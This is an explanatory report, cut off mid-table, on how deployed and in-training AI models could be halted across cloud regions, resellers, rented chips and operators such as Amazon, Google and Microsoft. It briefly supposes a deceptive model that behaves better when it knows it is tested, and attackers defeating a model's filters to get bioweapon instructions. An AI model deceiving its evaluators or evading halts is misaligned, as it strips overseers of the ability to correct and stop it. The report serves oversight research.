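# Halting a Deployed AI Model: Inference Spread Across Cloud Regions, Resellers and Neoclouds

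## How a trained model is served, and what it means to halt it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is essentially a very large file of learned numbers called weights. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google produces this file in a training run, which uses a large number of specialized chips for months. The developer then deploys the model by loading the weights onto servers, which use them to answer requests. This stage is called inference, or serving. Halting a deployed model means stopping every running copy of it.

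Training happens at a few large sites, but a finished model may run in data centers on several continents, through other companies' products, on chips that unknown customers rent by the hour, or inside government networks. Anyone who wants the power to stop a dangerous AI system therefore needs to be able to halt both training and deployed models, and halting deployed models may be a much bigger problem. How much bigger depends on who has a copy of the weights and whose staff run the servers.

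### The path of one request

When an application asks a model to summarize a contract, it sends the text to an endpoint, a network address that the provider keeps open for such requests. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain et al., 2025) describes the next steps in a system modeled on Microsoft's cloud. A global router chooses a region, a group of data centers in one geographic area, based on distance, network delay or how busy each region is. A second router, inside that region, forwards the request to one of the model's deployments there and then to a single copy of the model, taking the copies in turn. That copy occupies the memory of one server, typically with eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), or of several servers if the model is large. It generates the answer and sends it back to the application.

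The programmer sees only the address a request is sent to, not the region that processes it. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* lists every commercial region of Amazon's cloud as a possible destination for a request sent to a global profile, and AWS picks the region automatically. *HACO* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, describes similar global routing on Microsoft's Azure. Customers who need to know where their data goes can usually buy a service that restricts it. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes regional endpoints that keep processing within a chosen area, as well as global ones that send requests wherever capacity is free. Global routing keeps a service up when a region fails because the router sends requests elsewhere, and it would do the same if someone switched a region off on purpose.

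Each copy of a model can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so a popular model needs many copies. Developers of closed-weight models, whose weights stay with the developer and the hosts it approves, seldom publish the figures, but the scale can be estimated from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone may download the weights). *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a setup guide for the widely used serving program vLLM, lists the file size as about 893 gigabytes and gives a standard configuration of eight GPUs with a limit of 512 simultaneous requests. A provider with a million requests in progress at once would need 1,000,000 ÷ 512, or nearly 2,000 copies, on about 15,600 GPUs. The true number would probably be higher, because long documents fill a server's memory well before it reaches the request limit.

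Serving does not change the weights, so the copies stay identical and none depends on another. A provider can add or remove a copy without disturbing the rest. This complicates a halt, because one that misses a single copy out of 2,000 leaves the complete model running, though for fewer people at a time.

Providers also have commercial reasons to spread copies of a model across regions. *SkyWalker* (2025), a paper on balancing load between regions, reports that providers commonly make long-term commitments to chips in each region where there is demand. It proposes instead that they reserve enough chips for the peak in total worldwide demand, divide them among the regions nearest users, and let busy regions send their overflow to quiet ones. This saves money because people in Asia and America work at different hours. Sharing load this way also ties the regions more closely together.

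Copies of a model can differ in size. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a single serving system spread over 96 GPUs in twelve servers, so one host's copy may use twelve times as much hardware as another's. Many running models are also near-copies, because customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own data. This produces a new file of weights with most of the old abilities. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyzes 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform that hosted 9,174 models. Individual users had deployed 5,252 of these as private models, including fine-tuned variants. Whoever orders a halt has to decide whether it covers the variants and, if so, find them.

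### Six ways of serving

In the simplest case, one company trains the model, keeps the weights and runs the servers. Usually more than one company is involved. The operator is the party whose staff and software run the servers that hold the weights. It need not be the developer, the owner of the chips or the company that bills the customer.

| Way of serving | Who holds the weights | Who is the operator |
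|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, often on chips it rents |
| Hyperscaler's platform (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | Usually the cloud company, by agreement with the developer | The cloud company, or on some platforms the developer |
| Reseller | The hosts behind it; the reseller has no copy | Those hosts |
| Rented chips | The customer who rents them | The customer; the landlord controls the machines and the power |
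| Downloaded copy | Whoever downloaded the file | The same person or company |
| Sovereign deployment | A state, or a company under its legal or physical control | The state or that company |

The first row does not show who owns the hardware. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI run predominantly on capacity rented from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. (CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips.) The cloud company could therefore cut the power to a developer's own service if the developer would not or could not halt it. Anthropic operates Claude on some of the hyperscalers' platforms, and its partners operate it on others.

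Resellers add a layer between users and the companies that host a model, but they don't run more copies of it. OpenRouter, a large reseller, sells access to many models through a single address. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) reports that, under its published rules, OpenRouter favors the cheapest host by default, takes recent outages into account and falls back on the remaining hosts when one fails. If several companies host the same model and one of them halts it, OpenRouter would treat the halt as an outage and send requests to the others.

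Customers often run downloaded weights on rented chips. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, publishes the command for starting DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight Nvidia chips. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* allows 90 minutes to three hours for the download and up to 90 minutes for the first start. Someone with a prepared cluster could start the download in the morning and have the model running by the afternoon.

Customers mix these arrangements. Slack, the workplace messaging company, first ran outside models in a sealed section of Amazon's cloud, where its engineers managed server scaling but had no access to the weights. It then moved to Bedrock, Amazon's managed platform, which sends its requests to whichever US region has spare capacity, and by early 2026 it had added Google's cloud. Slack's own software routes requests across these services and has backup models listed for every feature. If a model slows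 down or returns errors, the software diverts most requests to another model and sends the affected endpoint only a few until it recovers, so Slack users might not notice if someone halted a model.

### Why anyone would need to stop a model quickly

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with advanced AI, gives reasons to expect that some dangers will surface only after release, even though developers test models beforehand. A deceptive model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Users may connect a model to tools that make it more capable than it was in testing. In one of the proposal's hypothetical scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to work out prompts that defeat the filters on a stronger one. The stronger model begins to give out instructions for making airborne rabies, and the company withdraws it from all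 users. Large-scale misuse or a legal order can also call for withdrawing a model quickly.

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. *Deployment Corrections* points out that neither had been out long enough for much else to depend on it. The worry with later models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were withdrawn in June 2026, is that much else does depend on them. A sudden stop breaks customers' applications, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Not every customer has backups, as Slack does. A company that fears these consequences may hesitate, or may choose a milder measure and describe it in the same words as a full halt.

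### Four things people call "shutting down"

The mildest form of halt is blocking some users. The operator refuses requests from particular accounts or places, or serves only approved customers. All copies of the model keep running. This may be enough if the danger comes from a few known people, and it lets the remaining users keep their access.

Disabling an endpoint goes further, because every request to that address then fails. Customers see the same thing when an old model is retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one to which requests fail, and on the company's own service the caller gets a "not found" error. The servers may still be running the model after the address closes. In the system that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, one model can have several endpoints, and the cloud company can switch spare copies between its own products and outside customers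 in about a minute. Some of the work is overnight jobs with deadlines as long as 24 hours. Unless the operator also clears the queue, copies may keep processing jobs that arrived before the address closed.

Halting a model, in the strict sense, means stopping every copy. The operator ends the serving program on each server or cuts the power, which clears the weights from the chips' memory. Confirming that every copy has stopped is a separate task, and large providers do not always have a clear view of their own systems. InfoQ (2025) describes how three overlapping faults degraded Claude in August and September of that year. The causes were hard to find because Anthropic was serving Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the symptoms differed between platforms. One fault, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour.

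A halt is also easy to undo, because the weights file remains in storage. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, loading a model onto fresh servers takes about ten minutes if the region has the weights in a local store, and about two hours if they must come from another region. For that reason, *Deployment Corrections* lists a moratorium separately from removing the model or powering it off. A moratorium bans redeployment until an independent review approves it.

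Deleting the weights would make a halt permanent if every holder deleted every copy, but developers have reasons to keep them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could offer them again. Claude Opus 3's weights still exist, although Anthropic retired the model from general availability under that policy on January 5, 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

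### Measuring a halt

Three numbers make one halt comparable with another.

The number of independent parties that must act is a count of organizations, not buildings. A cloud company running the model in thirty regions is one party if it can stop all thirty with a single decision. A reseller adds nothing to the count, because its service fails once the hosts behind it stop running the model. A landlord who could cut the power also adds nothing, but makes the halt easier by providing a second way to stop the same copies.

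A halt lasts from the decision to halt until the last copy stops. If party *i* takes time *dᵢ* to receive and agree to the request, and time *sᵢ* to carry it out, the halt takes as long as the largest *dᵢ + sᵢ*. Switching off servers is quick, so *dᵢ* will probably be much longer than *sᵢ* wherever a party has to consult lawyers, customers or a ministry first.

The capacity still running after a halt is better measured in chips than in copies of the model, because copies differ in size. Chips differ too, so it helps to convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This is a rough measure of serving capacity, because memory often limits how many requests a chip can handle. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*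 page started from the supply of memory to estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

Heron, an invented closed-weight model, shows how the numbers can differ. It runs as 2,000 copies on eight H100s each, or 16,000 H100-equivalents in total. Its developer decides to halt it everywhere.

| Host | Copies | Hours until they stop |
|---|---|---|
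| Developer's own service | 1,200 | 0.5 |
| Cloud company A | 600 | 3 |
| Cloud company B | 180 | 8 |
| A government's closed network | 20 | 72 |

Four parties must act, and the halt takes 72 hours. After one hour, 800 copies are still running, or 40% of the original capacity. After four hours, 200 copies (10%) are running, and after eight hours only the government's 20 copies remain, which is 1% of the original capacity, or 160 H100-equivalents. A reseller that buys from both clouds changes none of these figures, though between the third and eighth hours it sends all its customers to company B.

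Whether Heron's halt went well depends on the reason for it. If members of the public were using Heron for fraud, the problem was effectively over after eight hours, because the public cannot reach the government's network. If Heron itself had begun to behave dangerously, the problem would have remained serious for the other 64 hours, because 20 copies with room for about 10,000 simultaneous requests were still running on that network, which the developer cannot inspect.

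Suppose a thief had copied the weights beforehand and was running them on eight rented GPUs. The remaining capacity is only 0.05% of the original, but there is now an unidentified fifth party, and the time until the last copy stops has no upper limit. The remaining capacity could also grow, because the thief can start another copy for every eight GPUs he manages to rent.

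## A frontier training run: how few sites and companies it needs

A training run starts from nearly random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change the weights so that the model would predict that text slightly better. They then combine their results so that they all start the next step from the same weights. The chips have to update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, so developers have traditionally trained each model inside one very large data center.

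Distance between sites matters because the links between them are slower than those within a site. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that builds systems for training over the internet, puts internet bandwidth at 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data center. For a model with 72 billion weights, a full update takes up 144 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Sending it takes 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second and just over a second over a link 1,000 times faster. Sending an update at each of 100,000 steps would take more than three and a half years on the slow connection and 32 hours on the fast one.

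The constant exchange also makes a run easier to stop than a served model, whose copies work independently. In a synchronous training run, if one group of chips shuts down, the others have to wait, because the next step needs results from all of them. The developer can restart the run without the missing machines, but it would have to choose to do so, and a halt would have to reach the developer anyway.

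Developers now seldom publish how many chips a run uses. The older figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) are 16,000 H100s for Meta's Llama 3 405B, 20,000 for xAI's Grok 2 and 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released. Outside the big companies, runs are far smaller. In August 2026, Marin, a project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion weights. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history. The run uses eleven Nvidia systems of 72 chips each for about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Those 792 chips are equivalent to about 2,000 H100s and would take up only a small part of either of the two sites described next.

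### New Carlisle and Memphis

Project Rainier is Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic, with its main campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. OODA Loop's *Amazon opens $11 billion AI data center in rural Indiana* describes a 1,200-acre site near Lake Michigan that had been farmland a year before, where frontier models train entirely on Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists eleven working buildings in December 2025, with a capacity of 471,000 H100-equivalents (about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips) and 626 megawatts of IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. By October 19, 2026, there were eighteen buildings, with 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts drawn by the city of San Diego.

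These estimates rely on satellite images, which Epoch AI checks for finished roofs, backup generators and cooling equipment. As a rule of thumb, it counts a building as operational about five months after the roof is complete. One check on the method came in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI then counted as operational. Even so, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that a power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

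Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI lab that was called xAI before SpaceX bought it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces its growth from 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 1,112,000 in June 2026. Epoch AI's newest figures, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, make it the largest known AI data center by both measures. Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first by power in early November, and the error bars are wide enough that the order could easily be wrong. SpaceX said it had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity across the whole company at the end of the second quarter of 2026 and expected to pass two by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026).

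In its IPO filing, SpaceX calls itself the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". Epoch AI notes that SpaceX reaches about one gigawatt by counting Colossus 2 together with the older Colossus 1. A site's size sets only an upper limit on the size of a training run there, because owners can divide a data center among several customers and many jobs. Each of these two sites could hold more than twenty runs of Behemoth's size at once.

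### Who could stop a run at either site

At New Carlisle, Anthropic's engineers could stop an Anthropic run by ending the training program. They would need nobody's permission, and no customer would notice, because nobody outside the company uses a half-trained model. Amazon, which owns the machines, could also stop the run on its own by disconnecting them or switching them off.

Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceX acquired in 2026. If Anthropic trained a model there, the situation would be the same as in Indiana, with SpaceX as the landlord. But if SpaceXAI trained one and refused to stop, there would be no independent landlord to turn to, because one company owns the lab, the chips and the buildings.

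The electricity company may not be able to stop the computers by cutting off Memphis's public grid, either. To power the site quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that dedicated medium-voltage lines carry the site's own supply from the Southaven Power Plant there.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 paper on governance, gives the usual reason for treating training as the natural place to control AI, which is that single large data centers are easy to detect and few organizations have them. Epoch AI's data support the paper's claim about data centers. Of the 99 that Epoch AI covers, the five largest account for 4.4 of 15.7 gigawatts, or 28%, and belong to five companies (SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft). Epoch AI also finds that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled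 every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, so the biggest training runs can keep growing on one campus.

Satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. The same halls may be used for a training run one month and for answering customers' requests the next. A government could order Amazon to switch off New Carlisle without knowing anything about the jobs inside, but that would also stop any other work running there. To stop only the training run, it would need the developer's cooperation or an inspector with access to the machines.

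### How much computing power the developers have

Even a large site holds only part of a large developer's computing capacity. New Carlisle held about 40% of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at that date, counting the chips they use regardless of who owns them.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
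|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo on its rival |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
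| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

The figure for OpenAI is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that what OpenAI added in each period matched the mix of chips Nvidia was then selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times the arithmetic, so a megawatt supports the equivalent of about 1,210 H100s. Epoch also allows for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for a 10% chance that they include cooling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the power-based figure.

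Anthropic's number is less reliable. It starts from OpenAI's estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, almost three-quarters of OpenAI's own, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and a late burst of growth might explain the gap. At Meta, the lab's chips are hard to separate from the ones that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its range for the split "pretty rough". The estimate for Anthropic also includes chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers, while the one for OpenAI probably leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft.

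The five medians add up to 6.1 million. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world total depends on the assumed delay between a chip's sale and its installation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. With a three-month delay, about 16 million were working and the five developers had 38% of them. OpenAI had 11%, within the essay's range of 10 to 15%. With a six-month delay, only 12 million were working, and 6.1 million would be just over half. But a longer delay would also shrink the estimates for Google and Meta, which are based on chip sales, so the essay's conclusion that the five probably had under half of the world's capacity still looks right.

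The share has probably risen in the year since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and in May Epoch AI expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry. Anyone trying to reach every developer able to train at this scale would still need to contact only five companies, but that list would miss many others with enough chips to run a model after training, since most of the world's capacity lay elsewhere.

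### How little of it goes to the final run

The final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, takes up a small share of the developer's spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of it to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose accounts became public when they listed on the stock exchange.

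These are shares of spending. Experiments lose more chip time than final runs do to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so the final runs' share of the computation was probably somewhat higher.

According to the Chip Users explorer, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after giving more to research in 2024. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of OpenAI's computing. That is a guess, since the tenth is a 2024 figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40, but considers these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. Z.ai spent twenty times as much on research computing as on inference in the first half of 2025, presumably because it had far fewer users to serve.

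A developer that stopped its final training run would still keep about 95% of its chips busy, and much of that work would go into improving the next model. Experiments are also much easier to move than a final run. Before the main run, Marin's team trained four trial models, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion weights, to check that the main model would train stably. Together they took about 1% of the main run's computing, roughly what 20 H100s could do in three months. Stopping one frontier run means reaching one company, but stopping the research behind it would mean watching thousands of small jobs that could run almost anywhere.

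### One run at several sites

The largest developers may outgrow single campuses, because five or ten gigawatts of electricity is hard to find in one place. Newer training methods make it easier to split a run across sites by reducing how often chips must exchange data. In the simplest version, each site takes many training steps on its own before the sites exchange results, while the chips within each site still communicate constantly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart and finds it feasible, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Microsoft and Google are already building linked gigawatt data centers, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

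The developer could still stop such a run at all twelve sites with one decision. If the developer didn't want to stop, the run would be harder to halt than one at a single site, because each landlord controls only its own part and the sites may lie in several states or countries. If a run used ten equal sites and a government closed one, the run would probably stall until the developer rearranged it, and then take about 11% longer than planned. At New Carlisle, closing the one site would stop the run until the developer found somewhere else to continue it.

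### Training that consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning makes the two kinds of halt harder to distinguish. Developers use it after the first stage of training to improve a model at tasks such as programming. Many copies of the model attempt the same problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The copies then try again with the new weights. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and Denain and Wu account for this in their cost estimates by assuming that reinforcement learning uses a smaller share of a chip's arithmetic capacity than earlier training.

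The copies need only occasional fresh weights and a way to send back their attempts. They don't exchange updates with each other at every step, so a developer can place them further from the trainer than the chips in an ordinary run can be from each other. A full halt therefore means stopping both the trainer and the copies. Stopping the trainer freezes the weights and ends the learning, but the copies may keep running the version they last loaded until someone stops them too. Stopping the copies matters more if the worry is what the model might do while attempting its tasks, for instance with access to tools. One developer would normally control both, so the halt takes more steps but doesn't involve more parties.

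### Training over the internet

The real exception to the one-company rule is training by volunteers or paid contributors who link their own machines over the internet. These models have grown quickly. *Covenant-72B*, a paper from March 2026, compares the main attempts. INTELLECT-1 trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Psyche Consilience was working on one with 40 billion weights. In both, the organizers approved each participant. *Covenant-72B* describes a 72-billion-weight model that anyone could help train without approval, in a run substantially larger than any earlier one over globally scattered machines. The model scored competitively with K2 and the LLaMA models, which were trained in ordinary data centers but were well behind the frontier by then.

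A later, smaller run used mostly consumer graphics cards on internet connections. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report training Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights, for 40 days on 330 machines that joined and left during the run. The system was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s in one place, which is much better than the difference in bandwidth alone would suggest.

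By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. That gives 2.6 × 10²² operations for Pluralis-8B, which was trained on 500 billion tokens. Marin's run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴, a hundred times more, and uses 792 chips. So scattered machines can train useful models, but these results give no reason to think they could soon replace a campus like New Carlisle.

These small runs are harder to halt, though. Avraham and colleagues designed their system to keep going when machines drop out, so switching off 50 of the 330 would slow the run but not end it. Approved participants are at least on a list, but an open run may not have one, and its contributors may live in dozens of countries. These runs have two weak points. Agora divides the model among the machines, so one contributor's section is useless without the others. Somebody also has to write the software, choose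 the data and start the run, so an authority has at least one party to look for. If the contributors can coordinate without that party, stopping the run becomes more like stopping an open-weight model that anyone can host.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

Training runs last for months on thousands of chips, some of which will fail. Developers therefore save checkpoints, files that hold the current weights and the other numbers the training program needs to resume. If a run goes wrong, they can also return to an earlier checkpoint and try different settings. After a halt ordered from outside, a developer can resume from a checkpoint as it would after a chip failure. A developer that saves every hour and stops a 90-day run on day 80 would lose at most an hour of work and could finish the model about ten days after restarting.

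A checkpoint is also a model that someone can run. Early ones are of little use, but one from day 80 may have most of the finished model's abilities, and anyone who copied it would not need to finish the training. A closed-weight developer normally keeps its checkpoints private, stored at its training sites, so few parties have to agree to seal or delete them. Some open projects publish theirs. Huxiu lists BLOOM, Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 among those that released data, code, logs or intermediate checkpoints. Where checkpoints are public, the organizers can stop their own run but cannot prevent others from continuing it.

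Resuming a frontier run on 32,000 H100s would take far more hardware than a small company is likely to own, but each of the five largest data centers has room for more than twenty runs of that size. A developer that lost access to New Carlisle would have to find another company willing to host the run, copy the files there and perhaps rewrite software made for Amazon's chips. To keep the run stopped, a government would have to watch the few companies able to host it as well as the developer.

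## Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

Developers of closed-weight models often let other companies sell the models, and some of those companies also run them. For example, the three biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all offer Anthropic's Claude models. The family includes the small, fast Haiku, the larger Sonnet and Opus, the more capable Fable, and Mythos, which Anthropic supplies only to selected customers. A company that already rents computers from Amazon can add Claude to its bill and let employees sign in with their existing accounts.

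Between them, the three clouds sell Claude in six versions.

| Version | Where Claude runs | Operator | What the cloud company could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Stop every copy |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | Close customers' access |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Microsoft's cloud | Anthropic | Close access or switch off the machines |
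| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | Close access |
| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google's cloud | Google | Stop every copy |
| Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Google's cloud | Anthropic | Close access or switch off the machines |

The last column is an inference from how each version works. The contracts may limit when a cloud company can do these things.

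A customer's bill does not reliably show which company operates Claude. Customers of Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, pay for Claude on their Azure bill, but Microsoft's documentation lists Anthropic as both seller and operator (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Amazon operates Bedrock, but AWS's *Claude Opus 5* tells customers to look for the charges under the model's developer.

### Two versions on Amazon's cloud

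Amazon runs each outside developer's models in a separate Bedrock account, a closed-off set of machines and files. The developer cannot get into that account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore cannot log in and stop the copies of Claude on Bedrock, and would have to ask Amazon to take Opus 5 off the platform.

Amazon's own engineers cannot log in to the newest Bedrock machines either. AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a serving system with no remote log-in tools. Engineers manage it through automated commands, and the machines accept new software only if it has a valid signature. For the services that handle weights, a security chip also produces signed measurements of the software so that changes can be detected. These measures should make it hard for one dishonest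 employee to copy the weights, but they shouldn't slow a halt much, because Amazon can presumably withdraw a model with the same kind of automated command.

Amazon can revoke access to a model without Anthropic's help. It did so with Fable 5 in June 2026, and later announced the model's return in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

Amazon also enforces the rules on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and checks them automatically. Amazon's staff may read whatever the software flags. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Amazon doesn't share the stored material with the model's developer, and it can suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't answer its questions. Securosis, a security analysis firm, criticized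 Amazon for introducing data retention without warning and alongside new models, because customers' lawyers tend to need time for such changes.

If criminals used Claude through Bedrock, Amazon would probably see the evidence first. Anthropic knows the model better but would depend on Amazon to tell it that something was wrong. Criminals who spread their work over several clouds might not stand out on any one of them.

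Anthropic itself runs the Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon supplies the log-in system, audit records and invoice. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes the data as leaving "the AWS boundary", meaning the part of the cloud for which Amazon takes responsibility. A request could leave that boundary and still run on an Amazon chip, because Anthropic rents much of its capacity from Amazon.

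Anthropic could stop this version on its own. If Amazon closed it by blocking customer sign-ins, the copies of the model behind it could keep running for Anthropic's other customers. Halting only one of the two versions would also be easy to get around, because a business that lost Opus 5 on Bedrock could sign up for the Claude Platform with the same Amazon account and resume using the model after changing some of its software.

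### Microsoft as landlord and shopkeeper

Customers setting up Claude in Foundry choose between two hosting options. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates both, one on Microsoft's machines and one on its own. Microsoft likewise says that in the Azure option, Anthropic operates the inference, processes the data and is responsible for the service's reliability. Because the two companies agree, this is the clearest of the six arrangements.

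Only seven of the eighteen Claude models in Foundry run on Microsoft's machines, and these are a subset of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's side. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* sets a goal of eventually offering the same models and features through both hosting options, which would put the strongest models on Azure hardware too.

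Anthropic can halt a model in Foundry by stopping it under both options. Microsoft could switch off the Azure machines, but for Fable or Mythos it could only block requests, which arrive at Azure addresses and then go to Anthropic. Mythos users have to sign in with temporary tokens from Microsoft, which typically last an hour. If Microsoft only stopped issuing new tokens, some users could continue until theirs expired.

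Anthropic can monitor misuse more directly here than on Bedrock. When its safety software flags a prompt or an answer on the Azure option, the material stays on Azure, but Anthropic can review it. The software's scores go to Anthropic's own systems. This monitoring has gaps because customers with very sensitive work can arrange for Anthropic to keep no prompts or answers.

Some customers would prefer Microsoft to operate Claude itself. In a comment quoted by InfoQ (2026), engineer Gregor Beuster expected Anthropic's role as operator to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise". He found OpenAI's models much easier to get approved because Microsoft runs those itself. Customers like this want the cloud company they already trust to handle everything. That is a sensible way to protect data, but it makes a halt harder because each cloud company that becomes an operator is another party that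 has to act.

### Google, and what retirement dates show

Google Cloud sells a Google-managed version of Claude and an Anthropic-managed one. It recommends the first to customers who want their data to stay inside Google's boundary, and the second to those who want all of Anthropic's own features. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states that Google processes the data in the Google-managed version, and that inference for the Anthropic-managed version runs on Google Cloud. By contrast, Anthropic says only that data will leave Amazon's boundary when customers use the Claude Platform on AWS.

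In the Google-managed version, Google's platform starts machines, adds copies of the model when demand rises and replaces ones that fail, as Google Cloud explains in a post about the service. If an engineer trying to halt the model shut down the copies one by one, the platform might treat each shutdown as a failure and start another copy. The engineer would first have to set the target number of copies to zero.

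Who can access the weights is less clear at Google than at Amazon. Google must have a working copy to run the Google-managed version, but the two companies' product pages cover customers' data and don't settle whether Anthropic's engineers can access that copy. With the Anthropic-managed version, Anthropic must be able to load and update the model, which runs on machines Google owns.

The rules for retiring old models give better evidence of who decides. A developer guide also called *Claude on Google Cloud* explains that partners set the retirement dates on the platforms they operate, and that these can differ from Anthropic's. Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule. So the operator decides on planned withdrawals. In an emergency, a contract might give Anthropic the right to demand a faster stop, but the operator's staff or software would still have to carry it out.

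Opus 5 is on all three clouds, as well as on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic, Amazon and Google would all have to act to halt it there. Microsoft wouldn't, because Anthropic can stop the copies on Microsoft's Foundry by itself. Government networks that are cut off from the public clouds could add other parties. By comparison, Anthropic can stop a training run on rented machines without another company's help. Anthropic, Amazon and Google are all American companies, so a single government has some legal hold over every operator.

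### Global, multi-region and regional endpoints

Each cloud lets customers decide how widely their requests may travel. The names differ, but the choices are similar.

| How far a request may travel | Google | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
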